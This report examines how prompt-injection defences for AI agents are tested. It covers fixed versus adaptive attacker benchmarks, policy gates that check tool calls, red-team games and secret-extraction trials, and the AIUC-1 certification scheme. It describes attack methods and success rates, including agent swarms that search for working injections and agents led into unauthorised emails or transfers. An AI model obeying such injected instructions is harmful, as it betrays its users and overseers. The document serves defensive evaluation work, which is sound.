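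In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that its largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls that model the company's most robust yet on the external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Resistance has clearly improved, but the figures do not measure exactly how much, because the browser scenarios of July and the graphical interface of February are different tests.

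Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (November 2026) give the most recent and most sceptical account in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They report that the fixed attacks in earlier benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To find out whether this meant the problem was solved, they built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that share notes while searching for an injection that works.

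The test covered 100 scenarios, with up to 320 injection attempts at each. The most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each did so in only one.

These figures overstate the danger to a finished product in some respects. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google places around its models, and the attackers received a graded score after each attempt, which an outsider would not normally get. The attacker's goal was also a harmless, random tool call unrelated to the user's task, and a model that makes such a call might still refuse to leak a file. The researchers chose harmless goals to measure whether a model respects the user's authority separately from whether it recognises danger. They add that an attacker could combine innocent-looking steps to produce a harmful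 result.

A leading model can now resist nearly every saved attack and still fail against a new one in a third of scenarios. This supports the main claim of those who favor adaptive testing, even though these models are far stronger than the ones Nasr and colleagues attacked.

### What a fixed test can claim

Defenders of fixed tests can reply that a test is sound for the threat its designers specify. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) take this position explicitly in *RAISED*. They trained models to behave the same way whether or not a tool's output contains an injection. On AgentDojo, the training reduced the success rate of attacks on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. It also raised the share of user tasks the model completed under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%.

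Dhouib and colleagues state before giving any results that they consider only static attacks. In an appendix, they limit their claim of robustness to those attacks and add that a failed attempt to optimise an attack against the model would not be evidence that it resists adaptive attackers. Such an attempt can fail because the model is robust or because the search was poor, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

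The 1.0% is informative within those limits. The model wrote its own injections for training, and the test attacks came from separate benchmarks, so it had not simply memorised the test. Some real attacks are also static. For example, someone who hides one instruction on thousands of web pages, hoping some agent will read it, isn't adapting the attack to the office assistant.

The right threat to declare depends largely on what the attacker can practise on. Anyone who can open an account with a commercial assistant can try out attacks in private and use only the one that works. An assistant that a company built for its own staff is harder to practise on, but access to the underlying model may be enough, since CAISI's workspace attacks succeeded in three environments they were not designed for. An attacker with access only to a weaker model is much worse off. Hofer and colleagues found that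 attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, which agrees with the competition's results for Qwen3 VL. A fixed test is therefore more reassuring for a private agent on a model that outsiders cannot reach than for a public agent on a popular model.

Fixed tests are also good enough to reject a defence. When Dhouib and colleagues tested the Gemma model on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.5% of the time with no defence, 43.9% with Spotlighting and 34.1% with Prompt Sandwiching. These results are enough to show that neither defence protects this model. An adaptive attacker becomes necessary when the success rate of fixed attacks is close to zero, because the defence could be strong or could merely recognise old wording. The same concern motivates *AutoPI* (2026), a red-teaming method for agents. The paper says that, as models improve, a static benchmark increasingly measures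 "the staleness of its own templates".

### The attacker's skill and budget

Adaptive tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on the attacker as well as the agent. "Adaptive" can refer to quite different attackers. *PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes "defense-adaptive" attacks from "iterative-adaptive" ones, which use feedback from repeated attempts to improve their text. An attacker can know the defence thoroughly and never revise the attack, or revise it hundreds of times without knowing what the defence is.

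Knowing the defence does not guarantee a stronger attack. *RATION* (2026) presents an access-control system for agents and tests it with an attack that the system's developers tailored to it by hand. This attack succeeded less often than the benchmark's ordinary fixed set. The developers suggest that the fixed attacks were already strong because someone had optimised them against another agent. A team that ran only the hand-tailored attack could truthfully have reported testing with an attack designed for its defence, but the result would have made the defence look more secure than the fixed attacks showed. The developers also ran iterative attacks, with up to 200 runs of the agent for each task.

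Attacks with more access to the model do not always succeed more often. Hofer and colleagues compared a gradient method, which needs the model's internals, with a search that uses only the model's responses. On Qwen3-4B, the gradient method succeeded 24.1% of the time and the search 45.2%. On GPT-5, the search succeeded only about 5% of the time. Its results also depended on which model wrote the attacks. Stronger models wrote better ones, and some models with safety training refused to write any. These refusals lower the measured success rate without making the target any safer.

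A weak adaptive attacker can make a defence look better than a fixed test does. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive methods the same budget as their own, AutoDojo. Against DataFilter on GPT-4o-mini, the best of the four succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the fixed attack and 33.4% for AutoDojo.

Kurakin and colleagues varied the attacker more systematically, using four Gemini models both as attackers and as targets. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt.

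| Target | Attacker: 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: 3.7 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |

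A tester using any of the three weaker attackers would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score after 150 adaptive attempts at each scenario. A better attacker with the same number of attempts lowered the score to 87, and roughly doubling the attempts lowered it to 66. The extra attempts had an even larger effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose score fell from 31 to 6. Letting the attacker 3.8 Flash read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning also lowered the target's score, from perfect to 92.

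A stronger attacker, or the same one with a thousand attempts, might push the figure below the 66 in the table. The attackers' success roughly followed their scores on a separate test of finding and exploiting software flaws, so future models with better hacking skills will probably be better at prompt injection too.

Human attackers vary at least as much. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the competition's results. One participant contributed all 63 versions of a single attack template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered, several models might have looked noticeably safer.

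An adaptive test, like a fixed one, can show that an agent is vulnerable but not that it is secure. A failed attack proves only that this attacker, with this budget, did not get in. The adaptive test usually gives a tighter upper bound on security, because a competent attacker who reacts to the system will find more weaknesses than a fixed list of attacks can. But *AutoPI* points out that any evaluation that omits a technique can overstate robustness, however well it adapts the techniques it does use.

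The history of image classifiers suggests caution when developers adaptively test their own defences. Ma and colleagues recall a 2020 study that broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them adaptively. A defence proposed by He and colleagues kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models. That is much stronger evidence than a low score on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Still, the people who built the defence also chose the six attacks, and a determined outsider may do better.

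Adaptive tests are also hard to rerun after every change, because hundreds of attempts per scenario cost too much. If the score drops after a change, the cause may be the change or a luckier search by the attacker. Outsiders can seldom repeat the tests, because most researchers withhold their attack code and attacking models for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker that was openly available and reproducible, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's protections switched on. Their own method succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 attempts.

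Some groups now save the attacks that adaptive attackers find and let others test with them. Ma and colleagues released a library of the injections their software produced, which a team can replay as a fixed test. Gray Swan's organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL and on no closed model. They keep the more dangerous attacks private, but will run the full benchmark for researchers who ask.

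## The case for testing the code that enforces permissions

Adaptive attackers still find injections that work on the best models, so some engineers prepare for a successful injection against the office assistant by putting a policy gate between the model and the email tool. If an attacker persuades the model to request an email to a stranger, the gate blocks it. David C wants developers to put more weight on such safeguards than on keeping malicious text away from the model, and suggests judging an agent's exposure by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, also recommends limits that an attacker cannot lift by manipulating the model's input.

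*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which described a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. The monitor must run every time, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. A short program can meet the last requirement, but a large language model is too big to verify.

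### How a gate handles a tool call

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a gate called the Open Agent Passport. The "passport" is a signed record of what an agent may do and within what limits. If the office assistant used this gate, an email would go through these steps:

1. The model proposes a call to the email tool, with a recipient and a text. The software that runs the agent holds the call and passes it to the gate.
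2. The gate checks the assistant's identity. It verifies the signature on the passport and refuses the call if the passport is invalid, expired or suspended.
3. The gate checks scope, meaning whether the passport lists sending email among the things this assistant may do.
4. The gate finds the rules for email and compares the call's parameters with them. One rule might refuse any recipient who is not on an approved list.
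5. If no rule forbids the call, the email tool runs. Otherwise the agent receives a refusal with a reason.
6. The gate signs a record of the decision and adds it to a log.

The gate does not use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer. Uchibeke measured a typical decision time of 53 milliseconds. If the gate finds no rules for an action, or if the service that runs the gate is down, the call does not go ahead. The specification also allows the gate to refer a call to a person, but the reference version does not do this yet.

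The assistant is still the user's genuine assistant when it follows a stranger's instructions, so checking identity alone would not protect it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which determines whether they may take a particular action. They argue that a system should decide on authorisation at every tool call, rather than once at the start when it gives the agent a broad credential.

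The log is useful even when the gate blocks everything it should. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first sign of one.

### Testing the model and testing the gate

OWASP's outbound-email scenario tests the assistant's model, and a pass shows only that the model resisted one wording in one run. To test the gate, a developer writes a tool call by hand to email someone who is not on the approved list, and checks that the gate refuses it. This test needs no document or model because it assumes an attacker has already fooled the model.

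A pass on the gate test covers far more attacks. To send the file to that address through the email tool, an attacker has to make the model produce a call with the address in the recipient field. The gate bases its decision on that field, not on the document, so the wording of the planted instruction makes no difference. One pass covers every injection that ends in this call, including those nobody has written yet. The result also holds if the developer switches models, as long as the gate and its rules stay the same.

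Refusing one unapproved address does not prove that the gate refuses all of them. But the code that looks up an address in a list is short enough for an engineer to read and see that it treats all unlisted addresses alike. The engineer can then write tests for cases it might mishandle, such as an empty list or a second recipient in the copy field. This is the reasoning from structure that Dijkstra recommended. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) take it further in *Agenra*. They wrote the core of their gate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved properties of the code that runs. The proofs do not cover the Python code that connects the core to the agent's tools.

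The gate test also needs a control, because a gate that refused every email would pass. The developer can add a call addressed to an approved colleague and check that it goes through.

A team may also want to run the planted document through the whole assistant with the gate in place. It then has to record more than whether an email was sent. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) keeps separate records of the call the model generated, the call the gate let through, and the data that reached the recipient. Without a record of the generated call, a pass could mean either that the model ignored the instruction or that the gate blocked the call, and the team could miss a weak model because the gate stopped its calls. OWASP's tool-call check could give opposite verdicts on the same run depending on whether the developer logs calls before or after the gate.

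### What a passing gate still assumes

The gate's rules have to be right. Shivakumar and colleagues work through a task much like the office assistant's, in which an agent must email the public parts of a private report to Alice once. Their original rules did not say where the text had to come from, so the agent could send Alice unrelated public material. The gate enforced those rules correctly, and a test based on them would have passed. The revised rules require the text to come from a function that removes the private fields and the address to come from a designated directory. Under these rules, the gate rejects the raw report, any other address, and a second attempt even if the first failed. But a test based on them would still pass if someone had put the wrong address in the directory.

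Changing the rules can cause new failures, so gates need regression tests too. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once, and the gate checks its permissions in order, starting with the one for B. A developer widens that permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and cannot delete B, although it could delete A a second time. The change only added permission, yet it broke a legitimate task and allowed a forbidden one. Shivakumar and colleagues built checks for such revisions and tried them on 51 examples they had written. The checks approved all 21 revisions that left every legitimate task working and none of the 30 that broke one.

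*Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor can control everything an agent does and still allow the wrong things, because users can rarely specify in advance all that they want. The Kairos monitor applies a fixed policy where it can and refers the remaining cases to a "decision oracle", which compares the action with the user's task. Its designers do not assume that the oracle is always correct, and they include attempts to persuade it among the attacks they must test. A deterministic test can cover the fixed policy but not the oracle's judgement.

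Every route to the outside also has to pass through the gate. If the assistant gains a calendar tool and nobody connects it to the gate, a test of the email rules will keep passing while invitations go out unchecked. The Open Agent Passport works only if the software running the agent calls the gate before every tool call, which Uchibeke lists as an assumption. Neither a proof about the gate's algorithm nor a hand-written call sent straight to the gate can establish this, so a team also has to test the gate where it is installed.

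Finally, the permitted actions must be harmless, and they may not be. The assistant might send an approved colleague a file that they have no right to see. Several payments, each below the limit, can add up to more than the user would have allowed, and the version of the Open Agent Passport that Uchibeke tested checks each call separately. Surapani and colleagues call limits on such totals "aggregation bounds" and count them among the main unsolved problems in the field. A gate on actions also cannot stop an injection from making the assistant write a misleading summary, since that requires no tool call.

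Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks in which outside text is supposed to determine the action the deepest open problem. For example, a user may ask the assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The gate therefore cannot simply refuse whatever an outsider suggests. Current systems ask the user to approve the action. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some users click through such requests without reading them, which can create an illusion of oversight.

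Tighter rules reduce these risks but make the assistant less useful. If it can write only to approved recipients, it cannot answer a new customer until someone adds that customer's address.

### Evidence from two attack campaigns

Uchibeke tested the Open Agent Passport with a public game in which players tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The game had five levels, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest. By March 2026, all 879 attempts at the hardest level had failed. At the easiest level, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded.

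The same gate ran at both levels, with different rules, although Saleme, in *Every agent passport layer is grading its own exam*, describes the 74.6% as the success rate against the bare model. The easiest level's rules allowed almost any transfer, and the gate blocked only five. In another 202 attempts, the model never requested a transfer. The experiment therefore compares loose rules with strict ones. It shows that players could usually persuade the model, and that the gate enforced the strict rules every time the model requested a transfer.

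How much the result means for a working product depends on what the strict rules were, and Uchibeke describes them in two ways. In one description, the agent had no capabilities and a limit of $0, so the gate would have refused every transfer, including any a customer legitimately wanted, and no amount of persuasion could have won the prize. In the other, the rules permitted transfers to approved recipients within set limits, so the agent could have done some useful work. Uchibeke reports no figure for legitimate transfers completed at this level.

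The paper acknowledges other limits. The players volunteered and mostly relied on persuasion rather than attacks on the protocol, so the result may not hold for highly skilled adversaries. They also chose which levels to attempt, so the groups at the two levels may have differed. The game covered only banking, and the players could not read the rules they were trying to beat. The paper also discloses that Uchibeke founded the company that develops the gate. Even 879 failures in a row do not rule out a small success rate.

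In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of check on a chatbot without tools. They put three secrets in the chatbot's instructions and had another language model try to extract them. The attacking model sent ten messages per round and revised them based on the replies. The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, ranging from no defence to every defence combined.

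Only output filtering withstood the attacks, both alone and combined with the other defences. The filter is ordinary code that blocks a reply if it contains text from the chatbot's instructions. Each of the other five defences, tested alone, allowed a critical leak within 300 rounds. When the researchers combined those five, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted some information, but none extracted a complete secret.

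A check that runs outside the model can still be unreliable. One of the failed defences screened users' messages with fixed patterns and a separate classifier, and it was the first of the five to have a critical leak, at round 39. Deep and colleagues explain that a user can phrase a request in endless ways, whereas the filter only has to look for a short list of known secrets. Similarly, a classifier that screens documents for injections has to handle endless phrasings, whereas a gate only has to check the recipient.

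The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the scoring program, like the filter, searched for exact text from the instructions, so it would probably have missed a leak that got past the filter. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a reworded secret. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks in their final test, but they also describe the test as six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000. Several of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems.

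### Gates under adaptive attack

Narisetty and colleagues raised the main objection to this evidence in June 2026. They argued that developers had tested gates for tool calls mostly against fixed attacks, and that defences inside the model had also looked strong in such tests until adaptive attackers broke them. For example, Progent's developers reported that their gate, which checks each tool call against a set of privileges, cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%.

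Progent's developers also tried some of their own adaptive attacks, which succeeded between about 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues accept this as a start, but want outsiders to run a standard set of adaptive attacks on all such systems. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) lists four enforcement systems, including Progent, and notes that each came with its own benchmark. That makes it hard to compare the systems or to rule out that a benchmark favors the system it came with.

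Narisetty and colleagues then ran their own small test of Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a weak open model. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Progent uses a language model to write and update its rules, and an adaptive attack aimed at that component succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that the attack's new wording may also have made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the low figure could be due to a poor attack or a strong defence. One of the three environments was uninformative, because no attack worked there even without a defence. With Progent, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The researchers are from LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own security tools on the same principle as Progent.

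Ma and colleagues ran a broader test, attacking ten defences. Four of these, Progent, DRIFT, ROPE and CaMeL, restrict an agent's actions from outside the model. CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from. As a group, these four resisted attacks best. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time, even when the user's request was open-ended. Adaptive attacks succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as the fixed attack. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the success rate rose from 3.9% to 9.0%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a language model inside DRIFT that judges whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. They consider CaMeL and ROPE immune to attacks that only change the wording, if the policies are specified correctly.

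CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also interfered most with ordinary tasks on four of the five models. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent and ROPE lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points.

This does not fully answer the objection. The attacker in these tests did not know which defence it faced, whereas Narisetty and colleagues want an attacker that knows the gate's policy. The tests were also not entirely independent, since some of the researchers who ran them had helped develop ROPE and DRIFT.

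Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *INFUSE*, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its command line. They adapted Progent and a gate modelled on CaMeL to this setting and tested both on five models. Neither gate measurably reduced the attack success rate on any model. The only clear change was an increase, from 6.5% to 27.1%, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran behind Progent. Training Llama 3.3 70B to resist injections worked better, reducing the rate from 29.6% to 7.8%.

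Nguyen and colleagues limit these conclusions to their own adaptations of the two gates. The setting was also hard for gates because the agents read files, installed software and contacted other computers through the same kind of free-form command. Such a command has no fixed field for a rule to check, such as the recipient field in an email tool. The scoring may also have made the gates look worse. A language model judged each run from the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and was told to count even partial compliance. It may therefore have counted cases in which an attacker fooled the agent but the gate blocked the resulting action.

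None of these results casts doubt on the simple gate test, because the wording of an injection cannot change how ordinary code compares an address with a list, however well the attacker adapts. It is still unclear how much harm real rules allow, and how often an attacker can succeed by influencing a language model that writes the rules or judges doubtful cases. Narisetty and colleagues did not try a heavily optimised attack, or one restricted to actions that the rules already permit, and they name both as the next experiments.

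### Conformance and resistance

Many gates come with a conformance suite, which is easy to mistake for a security test. Agent Identity Protocol's *Conformance testing* describes a typical one. The suite supplies sample inputs with the correct responses, and any software that claims to follow the protocol must pass every test at its chosen level. Its stated purpose is to make implementations work together and follow the specification.

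This agreement matters because agents cannot work across two companies if one company's gate accepts a passport that the other's rejects. Such a suite can also include forged passports that every gate must refuse, so passing it is some evidence that a gate resists those forgeries. But if the specification doesn't limit who may receive an email, two gates can both conform to it and still send the file to the stranger.

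Saleme writes, "Conformance proves agreement. It never proves resistance." His example is the Agent Passport System, a project separate from Uchibeke's, whose test suite checks that two implementations convert the same data into identical bytes. He complains that only their own developers test these gates by attacking them, whereas makers of payment terminals must submit their products to independent laboratories. He proposes a neutral test that would work on any developer's gate and include attacks such as using a signed permission beyond its scope.

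Saleme has an interest here, since his Agent Security Harness is an obvious candidate to become that test. But he says that the harness tests the protocols beneath these gates, not the gates themselves, and that no one, including him, has built a neutral test for the gates.

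## The case for certification, and what a test suite adds before an audit

Saleme points out that makers of payment terminals must submit their products to independent laboratories. No such rule covers most agents, so a company that wants to buy the office assistant relies largely on what the vendor reports. Certifiers want an outsider to attack the assistant and audit the vendor against a published standard, so that each buyer can read the result instead of repeating the work.

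Few buyers could run their own red-team test on every agent they want to use. A bank that wants thirty agents would need permission to attack each one and a red team skilled enough to make the tests worthwhile. Drata (2026), which sells compliance software, calls this a problem of scale, because companies have more AI projects, vendors and scrutiny but no additional staff.

Buyers can't rank vendors by the vendors' own test records, because one vendor might run OWASP's email scenario and another might run 470 protocol tests. Each vendor may also have picked tests it expected to pass. Under a common standard, both vendors face the same requirements and someone else picks the attacks. An auditor can also examine things customers seldom see, such as the vendor's logs and its plan for a data breach.

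Vendors have their own reason to want a certificate, because nervous customers don't buy. Rune Kvist, who co-founded the certifier described next, told Fortune (2025) that worries about intellectual property had made customers wary of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. He expects liability to grow as agents move from helping with work to doing it.

### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Kvist and co-founder Rajiv Dattani present their plan to combine standards, audits and insurance. People often call AIUC-1 a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is an audit report on a service company's general controls, and many American businesses ask their suppliers for one.

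In July 2026 AIUC sent the full text of the standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The Board was consulting on how financial institutions should adopt AI, and AIUC included the text with its *Response to Consultation*. The text contains 51 active requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Active requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
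| Security | 10 | Detect prompt injection attempts |
| Safety | 12 | Test the system before deployment |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Write a plan for security breaches |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyber attacks |

Each requirement comes with controls, some that a vendor "should" implement and others that it "may" implement. Which requirements apply depends on what the agent can do and where it runs, and some are optional, including the one on flagging risky outputs for human review. A certificate therefore doesn't mean that an agent met all 51 requirements. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so a buyer needs to know which release the assessment used.

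Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. For the office assistant, it would run like this:

1. The vendor and the assessors define the scope, meaning which agent the assessment will cover.
2. AIUC reviews the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards, and looks for gaps.
3. AIUC works with the vendor to close the gaps.
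4. AIUC attacks the assistant as it runs in production, testing for prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls, and also for harmful or invented answers.
5. The audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms to the standard.

AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. The auditor's part can be fairly narrow. BSI, the British standards company, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

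Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that the attack library contains more than 5,000 scenarios. Many of these are versions of the same technique, so the number has the same weakness as Saleme's test counts. Mindgard adds that human red teamers try chains of attacks that scripts would miss. A certificate lasts twelve months, and the vendor has to pass new technical tests every quarter to keep it. Mindgard found no published procedure for when a certified agent fails a quarterly test.

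The standard's requirements for adversarial testing (B001) and for testing tool calls (D004) also don't specify a number of attempts, an attacker who adapts to the defence, or a maximum attack success rate. Kurakin and colleagues found that a score depends heavily on the attacker, so two assistants with the same certificate could differ widely in how well they resist attack.

A buyer who wants to know the difference has to read the report behind the certificate. The report is 100 pages long, according to *AIUC-1*, a podcast interview with representatives of AIUC and Schellman.

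### Where a vendor's own tests fit

Vendors can run a test suite on their own system before the audit (pre-certification testing). How much the results count depends on the requirement.

Pass/fail tests count most directly under C002, which requires internal testing before a vendor deploys a significant change. Its examples include adversarial prompts, "safety unit tests" and scenario walk-throughs. One of its optional controls is to connect the tests to a continuous integration pipeline, as OWASP's harness and Microsoft's RAMPART do. If the vendor of the office assistant runs the outbound-email scenario before each release, it can file the results as evidence for C002.

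Test results won't complete the file, though. The vendor must also assess the risk of each problem found in testing, and a designated person must approve the release and record why. The testing has to cover the vendor's risk categories, so a suite that covers only prompt injection isn't enough, because it leaves out, for example, invented answers.

D003 requires restrictions on tool calls. The vendor should limit the agent to approved functions, check the parameters of each call before it runs, cap the rate and value of transactions, and log what happens. This largely describes a policy gate, and the gate test from the previous section can show that part of the gate works. The vendor keeps the record of the refused call as evidence.

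OWASP's email scenario is much weaker evidence for D003. An assistant with no gate can pass it, because the model may ignore the planted instruction. The trace would then contain no unauthorised action, but the vendor would still have no restriction to show the auditor. AIUC gives a similar example, in which an agent might issue an unauthorised refund. Its evidence for D003 is the settings that authorise tools, the transaction limits and the records of tool calls. It lists a test that attempts unauthorised actions separately, as evidence for D004.

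D004 requires the vendor to appoint qualified outsiders for testing at least every three months, and to keep records of their qualifications and independence. B001 and four other requirements, on harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, customer-defined risks and hallucinations, also concern third-party testing. A vendor's tests of its own assistant are only practice for these third-party tests, but they let the vendor find and fix a leak before AIUC finds it. Mindgard also advises vendors to test between the quarterly assessments, so that any failure happens in private.

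A good result on a public test suite before the audit can still mislead the vendor. If its developers have fixed every failure in that suite, the assistant may still do badly against attacks that AIUC chose.

A vendor could also pay a consultant to run the suite. A consultant is a third party in the ordinary sense, and the wording of D004 does not exclude one. But AIUC currently conducts the technical evaluations for certification itself, so the consultant's results would probably serve as preparation too.

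For many other requirements, the vendor has no test to run. By a rough count, nearly a third of the 51 mainly call for a policy, a plan or a written record. E001 requires a plan for security breaches with a named person in charge, and E012 requires a list of the laws that apply. A program can check that these documents exist, but not whether the person in charge has the authority to switch the assistant off outside working hours.

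The two requirements in the society domain concern misuse for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main evidence for both is test results from another company, the developer of the underlying model.

### Mapping a test to a requirement

Developers of test suites often advertise how much of AIUC-1 their suites cover. In March 2026, Agent Security Harness' *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* put the coverage of Saleme's suite at 15 of 20 requirements. According to the project's PyPI page, version 4.4.0 "maps to 19 of 20 testable requirements".

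The March figures are inconsistent. The page names 16 requirements, and its percentages for the six domains imply a total of 26. For example, it names three accountability requirements and gives the coverage as 43%, which is three out of seven, but the July text has 15 requirements in that domain. It also gives the coverage of reliability as 100% based on D003 and D004, although the July text has two other requirements in that domain, D001 and D002, which deal with hallucinations.

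Limiting the claim to "testable" requirements was an improvement, since a test suite can't handle some requirements, such as writing a breach plan. But the project decided which requirements were testable, and the 19 it covers are less than two-fifths of the whole standard. A buyer who remembers only "19 of 20" will think the suite covers almost all of it.

The larger problem is that "maps" only means that a test and a requirement concern the same subject. To satisfy the requirement, a vendor has to produce evidence for each control that applies, and an auditor or tester has to accept it. The mapping also does not depend on the results, so an agent could fail all 470 tests and the suite would still map to 19 requirements.

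Some of the March mappings are hard to defend. The page lists E006, under which a vendor sets criteria for its AI model suppliers, assesses them and keeps records. The harness might reveal a flaw in a supplier's server, but the vendor would still have to do the assessment. The page also lists F001, on cyber misuse, because the harness simulates an attack campaign. The July text instead calls for the model developer's own test results.

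Agent Security Harness also offers a paid assessment, in which Saleme's team runs the suite for a client and supplies "audit-ready evidence" for B001, C010 and D004, which all concern third-party testing. The findings may be useful, but the client can't safely assume they will replace AIUC's evaluation. C010 is an odd choice because it covers angry, offensive or biased replies, and the March suite mostly tested protocols.

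Aguardic sells software that enforces policies on AI output. In *The AI Agent Security Standard. Now Enforceable as Code*, it says it implements the same standard's 49 requirements (the number before the July release) as 64 rules. Its public table shows 17 of the requirements and marks 13 as covered, one as partly covered and three as not covered. These figures can't be compared with Saleme's, because each company chose its own denominator. One advantage of Aguardic's table is that it lists the work the customer still has to do for each requirement.

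### Who checks the certifier

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, raises several objections to AIUC-1 in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. One is that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data the assessment includes. The office assistant's vendor could certify a version that only reads documents, then sell customers a version that also sends email. Zeltser advises buyers to distrust a certificate that refers vaguely to "the agent" and to ask which tools and model versions the audit covered.

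The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser says promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Schellman responds to such concerns by stressing that it only assesses and never advises, so it has no consulting work to protect. That removes one conflict of interest, but the firm still depends on clients who could go elsewhere next year.

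Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. Zeltser credits this argument to the security researcher Zack Korman. If AIUC makes its test demanding, it loses customers for both certificates and insurance. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the agencies gave inflated ratings.

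According to Schellman's account of the process, AIUC helps a vendor close its gaps and then tests whether the vendor closed them. This creates another conflict of interest, because a failed test reflects partly on AIUC's own advice. Certified companies also help shape the standard. For example, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, holds both the certificate and the insurance and is a technical contributor to AIUC-1.

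AIUC's founders answer that the insurance keeps them honest, because AIUC would bear the losses caused by any unsafe agents it certified. This is a real difference from the rating agencies, which had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated.

However, AIUC has less at stake than the reply suggests. According to Mindgard, AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, while a partner insurer issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on the size of the claims. Heavy losses would reduce its income and might drive the partner away, but the partner would bear most of them. The incentive also disappears when a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, since there are then no claims.

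AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the related argument that companies developing the most advanced AI should not pick their own safety auditors. It prefers mandatory liability insurance, because insurers would then risk their own capital on their assessments. By that reasoning, AIUC's partner insurer has the strongest motive to check AIUC's work.

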